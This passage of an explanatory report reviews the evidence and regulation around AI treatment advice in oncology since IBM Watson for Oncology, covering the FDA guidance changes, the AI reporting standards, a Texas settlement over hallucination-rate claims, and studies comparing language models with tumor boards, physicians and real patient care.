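In 2026 the FDA loosened its approach and said it would generally leave alone software that offers a single recommendation, when only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics had accused the agency of adding conditions in 2022 that were not in the law. The FDA made the changes without asking for public comment, and its commissioner said they would "cut unnecessary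 regulation and promote innovation" (Gonzalez and Newberger, *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, 2026). The changes would have helped Watson little, because it already gave several options and its problem was explaining them.

### Standards for studies and for advertising

Researchers have since agreed on what studies of clinical AI should report. SPIRIT-AI covers the plans for randomized trials and CONSORT-AI covers their results; both were published in 2020. DECIDE-AI, published in 2022, covers small early studies in which clinicians use a system in real care. The developers of these standards were responding to poor reporting across medical AI rather than to Watson for Oncology in particular.

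Under CONSORT-AI, researchers should report which version of the software they tested, how they selected and entered the data, how they handled missing data, how the output contributed to decisions, and any analysis of the software's errors. Similar rules would have answered several questions about the Watson studies, including whether Gil's tumor board chose treatments for stomach cancer before or after seeing the program's options. But most Watson studies compared the program's advice with decisions doctors had already made, so none of these three standards would have covered them. Reporting standards also don't require companies to run trials.

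Legal action over accuracy claims has been rarer. In September 2024 the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, announced a settlement with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarized patients' conditions for hospital staff. Pieces, whose software was in use at at least four large Texas hospitals, had advertised that it made dangerous errors by inventing information, which the company called "severe hallucinations", at a rate of less than 1 in 100,000. Paxton's office considered the figure probably inaccurate and possibly deceptive.

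Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no fine. It agreed to explain how it defined and calculated any such figure it advertised, or to have an independent auditor check it. The figure would have been hard to establish, because reviewers would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors to be reasonably sure that the true rate was below 1 in 100,000.

The case did not involve IBM, but applying the same demand to WellPoint's unexplained 90 percent figure for Watson would have been useful in 2013.

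### Language models and tumor boards

Most new work on AI advice in cancer uses large language models, programs such as ChatGPT that learn from large amounts of text and answer in ordinary language. Wu and colleagues found 15 such studies up to February 2025. Together, the studies covered about 650 patients, roughly as many as Manipal's breast cancer study alone. Eight had 20 patients or fewer, and the largest had 171. Ten reported agreement with the tumor board as a percentage.

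| Cancer | Patients | Model | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast | 10 | ChatGPT-3.5 | 16% |
| Breast | 20 | ChatGPT-3.5 | 50% |
| Breast | 20 | Bard | 20% |
| | | Llama 2 | 30% |
| | | ChatGPT-3.5 | 35–50% |
| | | ChatGPT-4 | 60% |
| Breast | 20 | ChatGPT-3.5 | 83% |
| | | ChatGPT-4 | 90% |
| Colorectal | 30 | ChatGPT, version not given | 87% |
| Lung | 52 | ChatGPT-3.5 | 76% |
| Five digestive cancers | 93 | ChatGPT-3.5 | 60–75% |
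| Cervical | 10 | ChatGPT-3.5 | 73% |
| Ear, nose and throat | 25 | ChatGPT-4o | 84% |
| | | Llama 3 | 92% |
| Prostate | 171 | ChatGPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus | 93% |

In studies of breast cancer, ChatGPT-3.5 agreed with tumor boards in 16 to 83 percent of cases. Some of that spread is chance. If a program matches 10 of 20 decisions, its true rate could be from about 30 to 70 percent. The studies also scored agreement differently. Watson sorted treatments into colored groups, but a language model writes text, and someone has to judge whether it amounts to the board's plan. Some researchers counted only matches, while others rated the similarity on a scale.

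In the lung cancer study, agreement improved when the researchers included clinical guidelines in their instructions to the model. Hospitals using the same model could therefore get different advice for the same patient if they gave it different instructions.

Wu and colleagues also describe a test of ChatGPT-4o on 138 patients with soft tissue sarcoma, a cancer of tissues such as muscle and fat. Experts agreed with much of the model's advice, but it sometimes invented information and differed from the tumor board on chemotherapy drugs and the order of treatments. Plausible inventions are a new kind of risk, because Watson for Oncology could grade a treatment badly but did not make up a study to support it.

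None of the 15 studies in the review's table is rated high quality and six are rated low, although the text reports only five low-quality studies among all 59 in the review. The developers have since replaced all the models in the table with much stronger ones, so the agreement figures are a poor guide to how the models available to hospitals today would perform.

Methods for evaluating clinical AI have changed less than the models themselves. In August 2026, ASCO AI in Oncology's *LLM Agent Shows Concordance With Tumor Board Decisions in Hematologic Malignancies* reported agreement between a tumor board and an AI agent on blood cancers. Such a result has the same limits as Watson's concordance figures. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Head-to-Head Benchmarking of Three LLMs in Endometrial Cancer Decision-Making* (2026) quotes the researchers as calling specialist oversight "mandatory" before a model's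 output informs a tumor board.

In *Evaluation of large language models for guideline-based clinical questions*, Borque-Fernando (2026) took a somewhat different approach and asked a panel of experts whether they agreed with answers from Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT about bladder and upper urinary tract cancers. This method lets experts accept an answer they would not have given themselves. But the questions came from guidelines, which help least with the hard cases where doctors most need advice.

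### Reading and diagnosis

Current language models can do much of the reading that IBM advertised. They can summarize a long medical record, compare it with a guideline and find relevant studies without a nurse typing in the facts one by one. At a cancer care conference in 2026, Puneeth Indurlal of the American Oncology Network said the clearest gains so far had come from assembling information (Gallagher, 2026, *AI Is a Copilot, Not a Decision Maker, Oncology Panel Says*). AI could collect data from PDFs, images and scattered files into one chart and help a clinician find the key detail in hundreds of pages of notes. MD Anderson had wanted much the same from its Oncology Expert Advisor, which often got patients' treatment histories wrong.

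AI still does not read clinical notes reliably enough for every purpose. According to *The pilot we killed* (Bruce, 2026), Nebraska Medicine dropped an AI tool for its cancer registry, the database in which a hospital records its cancer cases, after the tool's accuracy peaked near 80 percent. A doctor looking for one detail can check it against the original note, but a registry is useful because people do not have to go back to the notes.

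AI has also done well in tests of diagnosis. In June 2025, *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) reported that Microsoft's system MAI-DxO had correctly diagnosed up to 85 percent of a set of difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. That was more than four times the rate of a group of experienced physicians, who had to work without reference materials.

This is much stronger evidence than agreement with a tumor board, because each case had a known diagnosis, so the system could be shown to be right where the doctors were wrong. But it concerns diagnosis, while Watson for Oncology advised on treatment. Real patients, unlike those in written cases, may also refuse a drug, suffer side effects or turn out to be frailer than their records suggest.

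A 2026 study in Science came closer to ordinary care by including real emergency department cases. OpenAI's model o1 outperformed physicians on those cases and a range of other diagnostic tasks, according to epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026). The model worked from the patients' records and did not influence their treatment. A supplement to the Nature Medicine comment *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) lists similar successes but cautions that most such studies use simulated or neatly written cases, which do not establish safety or effectiveness in real care.

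### Evidence from real patients

One of the largest tests in real care took place in Nairobi, Kenya, where OpenAI worked with Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) compared nearly 40,000 visits to clinicians with or without a language model that ran in the background and warned them when it detected a possible mistake. Independent physicians who reviewed a sample of the visits found that clinicians with the model made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors.

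Fewer errors should be good for patients, and the study is better evidence than IBM produced for Watson for Oncology. But the share of patients who later said they felt no better did not differ significantly between the two groups. Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover anyway, so a real benefit could be hard to detect. OpenAI also helped run the study, which tested its own model.

ESMO's *Artificial intelligence can assist multidisciplinary tumour boards make faster and data-informed decisions* describes two studies in which professionals made fewer errors and agreed more often when they had AI support. These results cover the doctors' decisions but not patient outcomes.

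Some hospitals now plan how to measure outcomes before they start an AI project. Philip Payne, the chief health AI officer at BJC HealthCare and WashU Medicine in St. Louis, said his program would not take on a project without a clear way to measure its outcomes, according to Kayser (2026) in *AI Chief*. He also warned against relying on process measures just because they were easy to collect. He was drawing on decades of research on medical AI and did not single out Watson.

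No randomized trial appears to have shown yet that cancer patients live longer, or have fewer side effects, because their oncologists consulted a language model.
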